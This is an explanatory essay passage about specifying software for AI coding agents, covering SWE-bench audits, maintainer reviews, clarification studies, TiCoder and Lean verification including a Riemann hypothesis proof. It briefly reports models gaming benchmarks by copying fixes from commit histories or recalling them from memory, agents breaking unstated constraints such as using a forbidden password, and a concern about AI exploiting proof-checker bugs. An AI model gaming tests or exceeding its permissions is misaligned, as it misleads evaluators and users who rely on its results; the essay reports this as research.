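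The agents guessed the purpose so well partly because people had already recorded it. They had to cite evidence for every invariant, and 74 percent drew on bug reports, proposed changes or security advisories, while only 20 percent drew on documentation or reference works. The agents noticed that MongoDB, a database that largely follows Raft, could report data as committed before it was safely on disk. Raft forbids this, but the history of changes showed that MongoDB's developers had chosen it to save time, so the agents wrote a weaker invariant. A new program has no such history, so its developers would have to state that kind of choice themselves or hope that an agent asks.

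## SWE-bench: coding agents working from written requests

Specula's agents worked out what a program was for by reading years of bug reports and code changes. People who ask a coding agent to fix or extend a program usually type a short request, and the agent has to find the missing details in the code or guess them. SWE-bench, released in 2023, became the standard test of how well agents do this. OpenAI has since backed two improved versions and dropped both, partly because the tests that decided success were poor specifications.

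### Two specifications for one bug

Each SWE-bench task begins with an *issue*, a bug report or feature request that somebody posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. The issues come from 12 open-source Python projects. In every case the project's *maintainers*, who decide what goes into the code, have already accepted a fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the benchmark turns this history into a task:

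1. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix.
2. It edits the code without seeing the tests that will judge the result.
3. The benchmark runs the tests that came with the maintainers' fix. Some of them failed before the fix and passed after it, so they check whether the agent has solved the problem. Others passed both times, so they check whether it has broken anything else.
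4. The agent succeeds only if every test passes.

The agent works from the issue, but the benchmark grades its work against the tests, which are a second specification. Neither fully describes what the maintainers wanted. The person who wrote the issue may know only the symptom, and the maintainers wrote the tests to check their own fix, not every fix they would have accepted.

In one task, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reported that a function accepted a setting called `copy` but ignored it, and asked whether they had missed something. An agent could reasonably make the setting work, delete it, or conclude that nothing was wrong. After a discussion that the agent never saw, the maintainers chose to keep the setting for two more versions and warn people that it did nothing. An agent passes the hidden test only if its warning matches theirs word for word, though the maintainers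 presumably didn't care about the exact wording.

This test rejects correct results, so it is unsound as a specification. Tests can also be incomplete and accept wrong results. SWE-bench turned out to have both problems.

### Three rounds of auditing

In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 for how underspecified the issue was and for how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. A single rating of 2 or 3 was enough to discard a task. The developers flagged 38.3 percent of the tasks for underspecified issues and 61.1 percent for unfair tests. Including those with other faults, OpenAI discarded 68.3 percent of the tasks.

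OpenAI admitted that a rule this strict probably discarded some good tasks. But GPT-4o, its leading model at the time, solved 33.2 percent of the 500 tasks in the cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16 percent of the original. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the review had not simply kept the easier tasks, and flaws in the benchmark had caused many of the earlier failures.

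By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9 percent, and progress had slowed. OpenAI then had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 82 of them, or 59.4 percent, had serious flaws. This means at least 16.4 percent of the whole benchmark was flawed, whereas Epoch AI had estimated 5 to 10 percent. If none of the 82 could be passed honestly, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent, only 2.7 points above the best score so far.

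Most of the flaws were requirements that appeared only in the tests. For one task, the tests called a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed. For another task, the maintainers had fixed three bugs at once. The tests covered all three, but the agent saw a description of only one.

Some models passed such tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them needed a new `edit_only` setting that the issue did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the published release notes. All the frontier models OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory. This makes the scores hard to interpret, because a high score could come from remembering what the maintainers did or from being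 good at working out what they wanted.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI finally estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

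If 30 percent of the tasks were broken and a model passed 80.3 percent, then at least a tenth of all tasks were broken ones that the model passed. Weak tests may explain most of these passes. The engineers named weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, although the AI agents found them in only 4.1 percent. Memory and luck could explain other passes.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings. It had found some models cheating by copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record every past change to the code. This is specification gaming, because the people running the benchmark wanted to know whether a model could write the fix, but the tests could only check whether a working fix was present.

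One way to make the tests fair is to tell the agent everything they require. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* shows a SWE-Bench Pro request of 6,008 characters that mentions about 39 names from the code. A person who can write that has already done much of the design, so the specification problem has moved back to the person asking. Snorkel AI's own benchmark uses requests that read like a message to a colleague, and an AI agent follows instructions from experts to write tests that suit each solution. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) proposes a more modest change, that benchmarks at least publish the hidden requirements their tests assume.

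### Would the maintainers accept it?

Maintainers' own decisions are better evidence of what they want than the tests are. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from scikit-learn and two other SWE-bench projects to review 296 changes written by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that their projects had merged and accepted only 68 percent of them, so even maintainers do not always agree about what belongs in a project.

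METR allowed for this by treating 68 percent as a perfect score. After that adjustment, the share of changes that maintainers would merge was still about 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed.

Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the reported problem, and The Decoder notes that many rejections were for such functional errors. The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Claude Opus 4 satisfied the maintainers on just a few more tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were only in code quality, where the older model had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality.

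The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt, while a human contributor whose change is rejected reads the comments and tries again. METR expects better instructions would prevent many of the rejections. A project can write down its conventions once and reuse them for every agent and every future request, much as Amphion's experts did with their axioms.

More recent benchmarks include the maintainers' standards in the grading. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes 100 tasks, each based on a practising engineer's short request for a change to a large, unfamiliar program. The median request is 148 words and the median reference solution changes 471 lines, or about three lines per word of the request. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 63.7 percent, with partial credit. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit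 in all five of its attempts. Pigott selected the tasks because they were difficult for current models, so models should do better on everyday requests.

The requests could be short because the graders contained the rest of the specification. Each task has its own list of criteria, including faults that would make a maintainer reject the change. Nearly half of the tasks also include alternative, lazy or deliberately deceptive solutions to check that the grader works. In ordinary use nobody builds such a grader, so whoever reviews the agent's work has to supply the criteria.

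Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) uses similar criteria, and Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent on it in October. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, says that models still struggle to infer what users intend and respect unstated constraints. That may well be true, but the score alone can't establish it, because a model also fails when it understands the request but writes bad code.

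### Leaving things out on purpose

To isolate the effect of the request, researchers have removed information from tasks with known solutions. For *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) first collected 718 opening requests from developers to coding agents. They found that 88 percent stated only the problem, sometimes with a little background, compared with 7 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

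They then rewrote 381 of those tasks to resemble real requests and gave both versions to seven models. Success fell by 6.4 percentage points on average, and every model lost between 4 and 8 points. Some kinds of information mattered much more than others:

- For bugs, leaving out what the program should do instead cost about 8 points.
- For new features, leaving out why the user wanted them cost 3.4 points on average, though the effect was clear for only one of the four models in this part of the study.
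- Leaving out the steps that reproduce a bug, or details of the user's computer, made no consistent difference.

An agent can find most facts about the code by reading and running it, so it mainly needs the user to supply the intent. That supports the old objection, but the models still kept about 86 percent of their original success rate when requests left out nearly everything except the problem. The true loss in success rate may be larger, since the tasks came from benchmarks that some models have partly memorised. Kim and colleagues also did not test the strongest models available.

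*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether coding agents ask for missing information and whether the answers help. A language model shortened SWE-bench Verified issues to a general idea of the problem, and a second model played the user, answering questions from the full issue. The agents almost never asked questions unless their instructions encouraged it. When the instructions required them to ask, they solved up to 74 percent more tasks than they did from the vague issue alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of the success rate it had with the full issue.

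The agents were much worse at recognising when they needed to ask. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44 percent of the vague issues, even though it had been told that it could ask if anything was unclear. Qwen 3 Coder, a Chinese model about as good at coding, never asked, even when told that its success depended on asking. It sometimes guessed well. Given a vague report about how a program interpreted two-digit years, it used its knowledge of internet standards to work out which rule the maintainers wanted.

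The quality of the questions varied too. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code before asking roughly four questions, mostly about how the program should behave. DeepSeek's model asked straight away, and many of its questions were about technical details a user would be unlikely to know.

These experiments make asking questions look easier than it is, because the simulated user already has the answers. *SWE-Clar* (2026) uses a similar design for new software. An agent must finish questioning a simulated client, who has the complete requirements, before it starts to build. A client who has to try a working system before deciding, as Parnas described, could not yet answer many of the agent's questions.

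### The missing rule

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 48 computer tasks, such as setting the access permissions for a directory. They made six less informative versions of each task, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models with four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it sees, for 20,160 runs in all. They checked separately whether an agent finished the task and whether it obeyed the constraints in the full version.

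| What was ambiguous or missing | Change compared with the full request |
|---|---|
| Goal | 57.2 points fewer tasks completed |
| Context, such as which data to use | About 66,600 more tokens (pieces of text) processed per run, with no gain in success |
| Constraints, such as which files are off limits | 2.1 points fewer tasks completed, but 73.0 points fewer runs obeyed the constraints |

Users soon notice a missing goal, because the agent stops, asks a question or delivers the wrong thing. If a constraint is missing, the agent usually finishes, and the result can look exactly like good work. In the permissions task, for example, someone who checks only the permissions will find nothing wrong if the agent set them all correctly after using a password it was not supposed to touch.

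Huang and colleagues estimated that if every question had received a full answer, many unfinished tasks would have succeeded, but most of the broken constraints would have remained, since the agents rarely knew there was anything to ask about.

The drop of 73 points overstates how careless agents are in general, because the researchers deliberately provided tools that broke the rules, then judged the agents by rules that some agents had no way of knowing. A human contractor who had never heard of the rule might have used the password too. The study shows that agents seldom make up for a missing rule by being cautious, but it does not show how often real requests leave out a rule that matters.

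### Better guesses and less visible mistakes

There is fairly good evidence that better models more often meet ordinary requirements that the prompt leaves out. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They left some requirements out of each prompt and checked whether the models met them anyway. In 41.1 percent of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. The reasoning model o3-mini did this about a fifth more often than the smaller Llama 3.3.

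The models did best on requirements that almost everyone shares. They guessed 70.7 percent of those about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9 percent of those that apply in special circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather. Flash Fill's ranking had the same strength and weakness. All three models are old, and none was working as a coding agent, but the later coding scores are consistent with these results. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reports that its coding model's score on FrontierCode 2.0 rose from 24.1 to 41.3 percent between two versions built on the same base model. Part of that gain must come from better coding skill, and Cognition designed both the model and the test.

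The evidence that the remaining mistakes are harder to notice is weaker. Yang and colleagues found that an updated model was almost twice as likely to become much worse at meeting an unstated requirement as a stated one. One update to GPT-4o made it 48 percent less likely to write text that was easy to skim. A developer who never wrote that requirement down probably has no test for it either, so nobody gets a warning. Together with the broken constraints in *AM-Bench*, this is good evidence that mistakes about unstated wishes are easy to miss, but it doesn't show that they get harder to spot as models improve.

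METR's study is the closest to a direct test, and its results are mixed. The share of changes that passed the tests grew 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the share that maintainers would merge. That would mean more and more work that passes the tests but that experts judge to be wrong. But METR considers this trend shaky, and it was no longer statistically significant when only the leading model of each period was included. The faults that maintainers found in newer models' work were also generally milder. A study like this can't count the mistakes that maintainers overlooked. To settle the question, somebody would have to plant known mistakes in the work of older and newer models and measure how many the reviewers catch.

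For routine bug fixes, coding agents have clearly reduced the specification problem. A developer can briefly describe what is wrong and what should happen instead, and leave the rest to the agent. But reviewers now have to catch violations of rules that nobody wrote down, and they may not know those rules either. Writing down every rule in advance would put the work back on the developer, and in Yang and colleagues' experiments, models followed each requirement less reliably as the list grew, with drops of up to 19 percent. It may take less work to have the model state its guesses so the developer can correct them before it writes the code, which is the idea behind TiCoder.

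## TiCoder and its successors: AI that writes the specification

If saying what one wants is the hard part of programming, perhaps AI can do that part too. Researchers at Microsoft have worked on this since 2022 with TiCoder, a system that drafts small pieces of a specification for the user to approve or reject. Lahiri, one of TiCoder's developers, uses the term *intent formalization* for the general task of automatically translating a user's informal intent into specifications that a computer can check.

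These specifications range from very partial to complete. Take a program that finds the items two lists have in common:

- A *test* gives one input and the expected output. For `[1, 2, 3]` and `[2, 3, 4]`, the program should return `[2, 3]`.
- A *contract* is a condition that the computer checks whenever the program runs, such as that every item in the result appears in both lists.
- A *logical specification* puts such conditions in a language like Dafny, so that a verifier can try to prove that the program meets them for every possible input.
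- A description in a *domain-specific language* is complete enough for a tool to generate the code from it, much as Amphion did from planetary scientists' diagrams.

Lahiri advises doing only as much of this as the program needs. For everyday code, a few tests where the request is ambiguous may be enough.

### How TiCoder chooses its questions

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe how TiCoder works:

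1. The user describes a function in English.
2. A language model writes a batch of candidate programs and a batch of tests.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.
4. It picks the test that divides the candidates most evenly into those that pass and those that fail, and asks the user whether that test is right.
5. It discards the candidates that contradict the answer, and goes back to step 4 if there is more to ask.
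6. It shows the remaining candidates, together with the tests the user approved.

Suppose the user asks for "the shared elements from two lists" and approves the test above. TiCoder then proposes a test in which `[1, 2, 2]` and `[2, 2, 3]` give `[2, 2]`. The user says no, because each shared item should appear only once, and TiCoder drops every candidate that keeps repeats. The request did not mention repeats, and the user may not have thought about them until then.

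An even split is useful because either answer then removes half the candidates. If nine of ten candidates pass a test, the answer will probably remove only one. FlashProg also asked about inputs on which its candidates disagreed, but it worked in a small special-purpose language. Finding such inputs systematically is not feasible for Python in general, so TiCoder relies on the language model to generate good tests. Some questions eliminate nothing. In one case, the highest-ranked test used an empty list, on which 61 of 80 candidates crashed, and the user could only reply that the function was undefined there.

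A more serious weakness is that TiCoder looks for disagreement among its own candidates. If every candidate for the auditor's request kept one copy of each number, no test would separate them, and TiCoder would have no reason to ask whether the auditor wanted that. It also can't select a program that the model never wrote. On 427 short Python tasks, GPT-4 produced at least one correct program in a hundred attempts for 87 percent of the tasks, so even perfect answers from the user could not raise the success rate above 87 percent.

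### Fifteen programmers and three short functions

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder on 15 people. Lahiri describes them all as professional developers, but the study lists nine as academics. Each person did three tasks, and in each task had to pick the only correct program out of five. One task, for example, was to find the function that checks whether a string consists of two runs of lowercase letters joined by an underscore.

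For one task, participants saw all five programs. For another, they first answered yes or no to two tests, and TiCoder removed the programs that contradicted their answers. For the remaining task, they saw the inputs of two tests and filled in the outputs themselves.

| | No questions | Yes or no | Fill in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the programs correctly | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
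| Reported mental load (0 to 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40 to 84 percent was statistically significant (*p* = 0.001), but the rise to 64 percent was not, and neither were the differences in time. Both kinds of question significantly reduced the mental load that people reported.

One task helps explain why filling in outputs worked less well. The function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. When TiCoder proposed that the answer for `[1, 2, 4, 6]` was 0, everyone agreed. When people had to supply the answer, half wrote 3. But Fakhoury and colleagues point out that if TiCoder had proposed 3, some people might have approved that too. After such a mistake, TiCoder discards every correct program. Participants who answered yes or no caught both wrong tests that TiCoder proposed for the underscore task, where the errors were plainer. The study was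 too small to show how often people approve a subtle error in an AI's draft, which matters for any system that asks them to check one.

The setting was also easy because the functions were textbook exercises, the researchers wrote the prompts, and participants could not edit the code. Participants could ask the interviewer what a task meant, so they knew what they were supposed to want. Part of the improvement presumably came from having only three or four programs left to compare. The result is good evidence that concrete questions help people recognise the program they want, but we can learn little from it about clients who, as Parnas described, have not yet decided what they want.

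To try TiCoder on more tasks, Fakhoury and colleagues replaced the user with a reference solution, so every answer was correct. GPT-4's success rate on the 427 tasks rose from 67 percent to 82 percent after one yes-or-no question, and to 84 percent after five. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier experiment with simulated users, in which TiCoder needed fewer than two questions on average to reach a test that matched the user's intent. For small functions, then, users can get most of the benefit in very little time.

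### Scoring a specification before any program exists

Most people can judge a single test at a glance, but a logical specification is much harder to read. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, proposed a way to score one automatically, using only tests:

- To measure soundness, a verifier checks that the specification accepts the expected output of every test.
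- To measure completeness, a script alters each expected output in up to five ways, for example by dropping an item from a list or adding a random one. The score is the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects.

GPT-4 had written a Dafny specification with two conditions for the shared-elements task. With `a` and `b` as the input lists, the first condition comes to this, for every `x`:

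```
x in result ==> x in a && x in b
```

It requires every item in the result to appear in both inputs, and the second condition forbids repeats. Human reviewers had rated the specification "strong". One test had the inputs `[3, 4, 5, 6]` and `[5, 7, 4, 10]`, for which the result should be `[4, 5]`. The specification accepts that, but it also accepts several other results:

| Result | Original specification | With `<==>` in the first condition |
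|---|---|---|
| `[4, 5]` | Accepts | Accepts |
| `[6]` | Rejects | Rejects |
| `[4]` | Accepts | Rejects |
| `[]` | Accepts | Rejects |
| `[5, 4]` | Accepts | Accepts |

The arrow `==>` requires every item in the result to be shared, but it doesn't require every shared item to be in the result, so a program that always returned an empty list would pass. The two-way arrow `<==>` requires both. The original specification's completeness score was 0.6, meaning it rejected only 60 percent of the altered outputs.

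Lahiri managed to check 64 of 153 specifications this way. The scores mostly agreed with the reviewers' ratings, but they showed that three specifications rated "strong" were too weak. They also exposed mistakes in the tests, including one where someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125, so a correct specification failed.

That mistake shows the method's limit. The score compares a specification with tests, so somebody still has to know that the tests are right. The choice of altered outputs matters too, since Lahiri counts `[5, 4]` as a correct answer, but a user who cares about order would not. In Lahiri's words, "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". AI can find contradictions, propose examples and point out likely gaps, but it is still gathering evidence about what somebody else wants.

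Users may not need to learn to read Dafny. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes Astrogator, a system for Ansible, a language that administrators use to configure many computers at once. Astrogator turns the user's request into a formal query that reads much like English, so that the user can confirm it. A verifier then checks AI-written code against the query. On 21 tasks, it verified 83 percent of the correct programs and flagged 92 percent of the incorrect ones.

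As with Amphion, this required specialists to build a formal model of the field, which many users can then share. The query can still lack details the user left out. Councilman and colleagues give the example of "create a file at /some/path", which omits the file's contents, its owner and who may read it. A program could match the confirmed query exactly and get all of these wrong.

### Is it harder to specify a program than to write it?

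Benchmark scores suggest that language models are much worse at writing specifications than at writing code. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 189 programming tasks in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The best model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6 percent of them, adequate specifications for 52.3 percent and valid proofs for 4.9 percent. A year later, *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on competitive-programming problems. On a smaller version of that benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 97 percent on code, 57 percent on specifications and 14.7 percent on proofs. The two benchmarks use different problems, so comparing their scores doesn't measure progress precisely, and models have become much better at proofs since then.

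Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, asked AI models for formal specifications of 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8 percent right and GPT-5.3-Codex 57.8 percent. They then compared specifying with programming in one model by asking GPT-5.3-Codex for ordinary Python programs for 187 problems it had specified wrongly. It solved 153 of them, so it had usually understood the problem well enough to solve it.

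A specification is harder to write than a program partly because it must rule out every wrong answer, while a program only has to produce a right one. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a request for the first position of 20 in `[10, 20, 20, 20, 30]`. A specification that only requires the position to contain 20 accepts three answers, two of them wrong. GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted all the valid examples for 77 percent of the problems, but only 58 percent when they also had to reject all the invalid ones. Many of the invalid examples came from contestants who had tried to break each other's programs.

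Replacing the user with an AI judge did not work well either. When GPT-5.3-Codex reviewed 191 of its own faulty specifications, it approved 49.

These results support the old objection, but they compare AI with an ideal, not with people. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provided human-written specifications for 161 problems and required models to prove that their own specifications were equivalent. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used AI agents to audit the human-written specifications and concluded that 80 of the 161 were arguably wrong. Thakur, Lee and colleagues reviewed every finding and accepted them all.

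More than half of the faulty specifications, 48 of them, contained mistakes in expressing the idea in Lean, such as a missing pair of brackets. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a formula for the area of a triangle that, without its brackets, constrained the answer only when the base was zero. For a base of 2 and a height of 3, it accepted an area of 999 as well as the correct area of 3. Proof is a poor way to find such errors, because a correct program can satisfy a formula that is too weak. In Sosso and colleagues' audit, Claude agents proved that programs met 34 of the faulty specifications.

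The faulty references also made the models look worse than they were. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the human specification on only 67 of the 161 problems, yet the agents judged that it had written at least one valid specification for 159. The second figure is probably too high because Claude was assessing its own work, though the researchers inspected its reasoning. Even so, people who wrote these formulas with care got about half of them wrong, so it would be hard to justify insisting that people keep writing them. On CLEVER's small problems, AI seems able to take over the work of translating a clear idea into logic.

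A better command of Lean won't help a model determine which of two reasonable readings a user prefers. On 13 problems, the human specification was sound but none of Claude's matched it, because the English allowed more than one reading. When Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to list every admissible reading of the problems it had failed to match, the number of matches rose only from 61 to 65 among the 80 problems with sound references. The differences mostly concerned inputs at the edge of what the description covered, where many users wouldn't care what happens.

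The benchmarks understate this part of the work because people clarified many of the requests in advance. Ye and colleagues rewrote some of their original descriptions because they found them too short and ambiguous to write specifications from. The median description in Verina is 110 words, for a program of nine lines.

Scores can also be wrong in the models' favour. Nair and colleagues wrote a deliberately faulty specification that accepted every correct output in the tests and rejected every incorrect one, so the usual tests of outputs gave the specification a perfect score. However, its conditions on inputs excluded every input that the program needed to handle, so a program could return anything for those inputs and still satisfy the specification. Nair and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from 2026, on Verina in four setups. Their software recorded 469 failures when it tested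 the specifications' behaviour, and 357 of these came with errors in the testing software itself. Small differences between published scores therefore deserve little attention.

### Java bugs and network formats

AI-written specifications have been useful outside these exercises too. Lahiri reports an experiment on Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects. Language models wrote *postconditions*, which are contracts about a function's output, and these caught one in eight of the bugs, including some that Daikon, an older tool, had missed. Daikon infers rules from how a program behaves when it runs, so it can treat a recurring error as a rule. A description of the function gives a language model some independent evidence of what the function was for. The contracts are far from a complete safeguard, but they could be worthwhile if they are easy to produce and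 raise few false alarms.

3DGen also generates the code from the specification. Its AI agents read the English documents that define internet standards, then write a description of each message format in a domain-specific language called 3D. An existing tool, EverParse, turns the description into a *parser*, the code that reads incoming messages, with a proof that it is correct and handles memory safely. The agents use automatically generated test messages to find mistakes in their descriptions. Lahiri reports that 3DGen produced parsers for 20 network formats, including the one that computers use to look up website addresses.

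If the agents misread a standard and the tests miss the error, EverParse will produce a parser that correctly implements the wrong format. But the agents have an unusual head start, because standards committees have already debated the details and written them down, and other researchers have built a language for this kind of format. 3DGen therefore removes much of the engineer's remaining work.

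### Approving a document before the code

Coding tools have adopted a less formal approach called *spec-driven development*. Before writing code, the AI drafts a description in English of what it will build, and the user corrects it. GitHub's Spec Kit works this way, and so does Amazon's Kiro, which drafts requirements, a design and a list of tasks.

This gives the user a chance to notice a bad assumption while it is still easy to fix. A draft that says "return each shared item once" would settle the question about repeats without any logic. But the draft will include that line only if the model detects the choice, whereas TiCoder can find it by running programs that behave differently. Lahiri's other reservation is that a computer cannot check code directly against English requirements. Somebody has to turn the requirements into tests or formal conditions, or read the document and the code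 and compare them.

Whether this saves time depends on how long people spend drafting, reading and correcting the documents, and on how much repair work they avoid later. Lahiri says that Spec Kit makes it easier to trace code back to its requirements, but gives no figures for the time spent or saved. The timings from the TiCoder study don't provide them either, because the researchers had written the requests in advance and participants approved only two tests per task. A long document for a small change could well take more effort to review than the code would have.

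The case for asking users short, concrete questions is better. Such questions have reduced the specification problem for small functions, where users can settle an ambiguity in seconds and AI can handle the formal notation. For larger systems, somebody still has to decide the right answers, and there may be far too many for the user to approve one by one.

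## The Riemann hypothesis in Lean: a goal that can be stated exactly

A goal can be easy to state even when it is very hard to reach. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Their proof is 17 million lines of Lean, the language for computer-checked proofs used in the Verina benchmark. Mathematicians had already written the statement it proves, which takes two lines. This case counts more strongly against the old objection than any other here, because the people who wanted the proof had almost nothing left to specify.

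Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013, while at Microsoft. Since 2017, its users have built a shared library, Mathlib, so that new proofs can use definitions and theorems that others have already entered. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that the library contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors.

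### The hypothesis, clause by clause

The hypothesis concerns the *zeta function*, ζ, which turns one complex number (a number with a real part and an imaginary part) into another. If the real part of *s* is greater than 1, ζ(*s*) is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … . That formula fails for other values of *s*, but there is exactly one way to extend ζ smoothly to every complex number except 1. The *zeros* of ζ, the values of *s* where ζ(*s*) = 0, determine how far the count of primes can differ from its expected value. Riemann conjectured that every zero has real part ½, apart from some that are easy to find.

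Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces Mathlib's definition, which has five parts:

| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number *s*, |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if ζ(*s*) is 0, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and *s* is not −2, −4, −6 or any other negative even number, |
| `s ≠ 1` | and *s* is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of *s* is ½. |

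The negative even numbers are the easy zeros, which mathematicians call trivial. Without the clause that excludes them, the statement would be false, because *s* = −2 would be a counterexample. The clause has *n* + 1 instead of *n* because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, shows how easily that convention can cause a mistake. It gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem, that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* when *n* is at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because *a*, *b* and *c* could all be 0.

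The clause about 1 is there because of another convention. A function in Lean must return something for every input, even though ζ has no mathematical value at 1. Mathlib's version returns about −0.977 there, a by-product of Lean's rule that 1/0 equals 0. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, recall that Loeffler's first formal statement of the hypothesis left this clause out, and that the mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the value at 1 had happened to be 0, the statement without the clause would have been "trivially false". Since it isn't 0, the clause makes no difference, and Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* includes a Lean proof that the two versions are equivalent. Still, an expert writing two lines about a famous problem needed colleagues to notice the gap.

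A reader also has to trust Mathlib's definitions of the complex numbers and of ζ, but can check that ζ is defined correctly without following its technical construction. Mathlib's *Definition of the Riemann zeta function* includes theorems that work like tests of a program, except that they cover every input. They show that the function equals the endless sum wherever the real part of *s* is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, apart from its value at 1.

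Those theorems rely on further definitions, such as those of limits and powers. Sutherland's file of the statements to be proved, with everything they depend on, contains 51,692 definitions and theorems, compared with 1,468,418 for the full proof. Presumably nobody read all 51,692 for this purpose. But they come from a library that hundreds of people use for other work, so a serious mistake in a basic definition would probably have caused problems in that work.

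### Certified in a day

Alpöge published a four-page note and the Lean code, but no paper, as Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that only one of the more than 175,000 files contained any comments. Nobody could have read the proof in a day. But in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release, using four criteria from Xena's post:

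1. The formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people confirmed this.
3. The code proves that statement. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge's code proved.
4. The proof is valid. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

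Comparing the statements matters because a word could be redefined somewhere in the 17 million lines, and a theorem that looked like the Riemann hypothesis could then be about some other function. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, because a proof that used an additional axiom could have assumed what it was supposed to prove.

The checkers could also have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a worry that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics, which would be specification gaming. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. But AI models had become very good at finding bugs, so he wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. According to Sutherland, con-leche checked the whole Riemann proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer.

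For this task, delegation solved the specification problem because people had already stated the goal and computers could check the result even if no one understood it.

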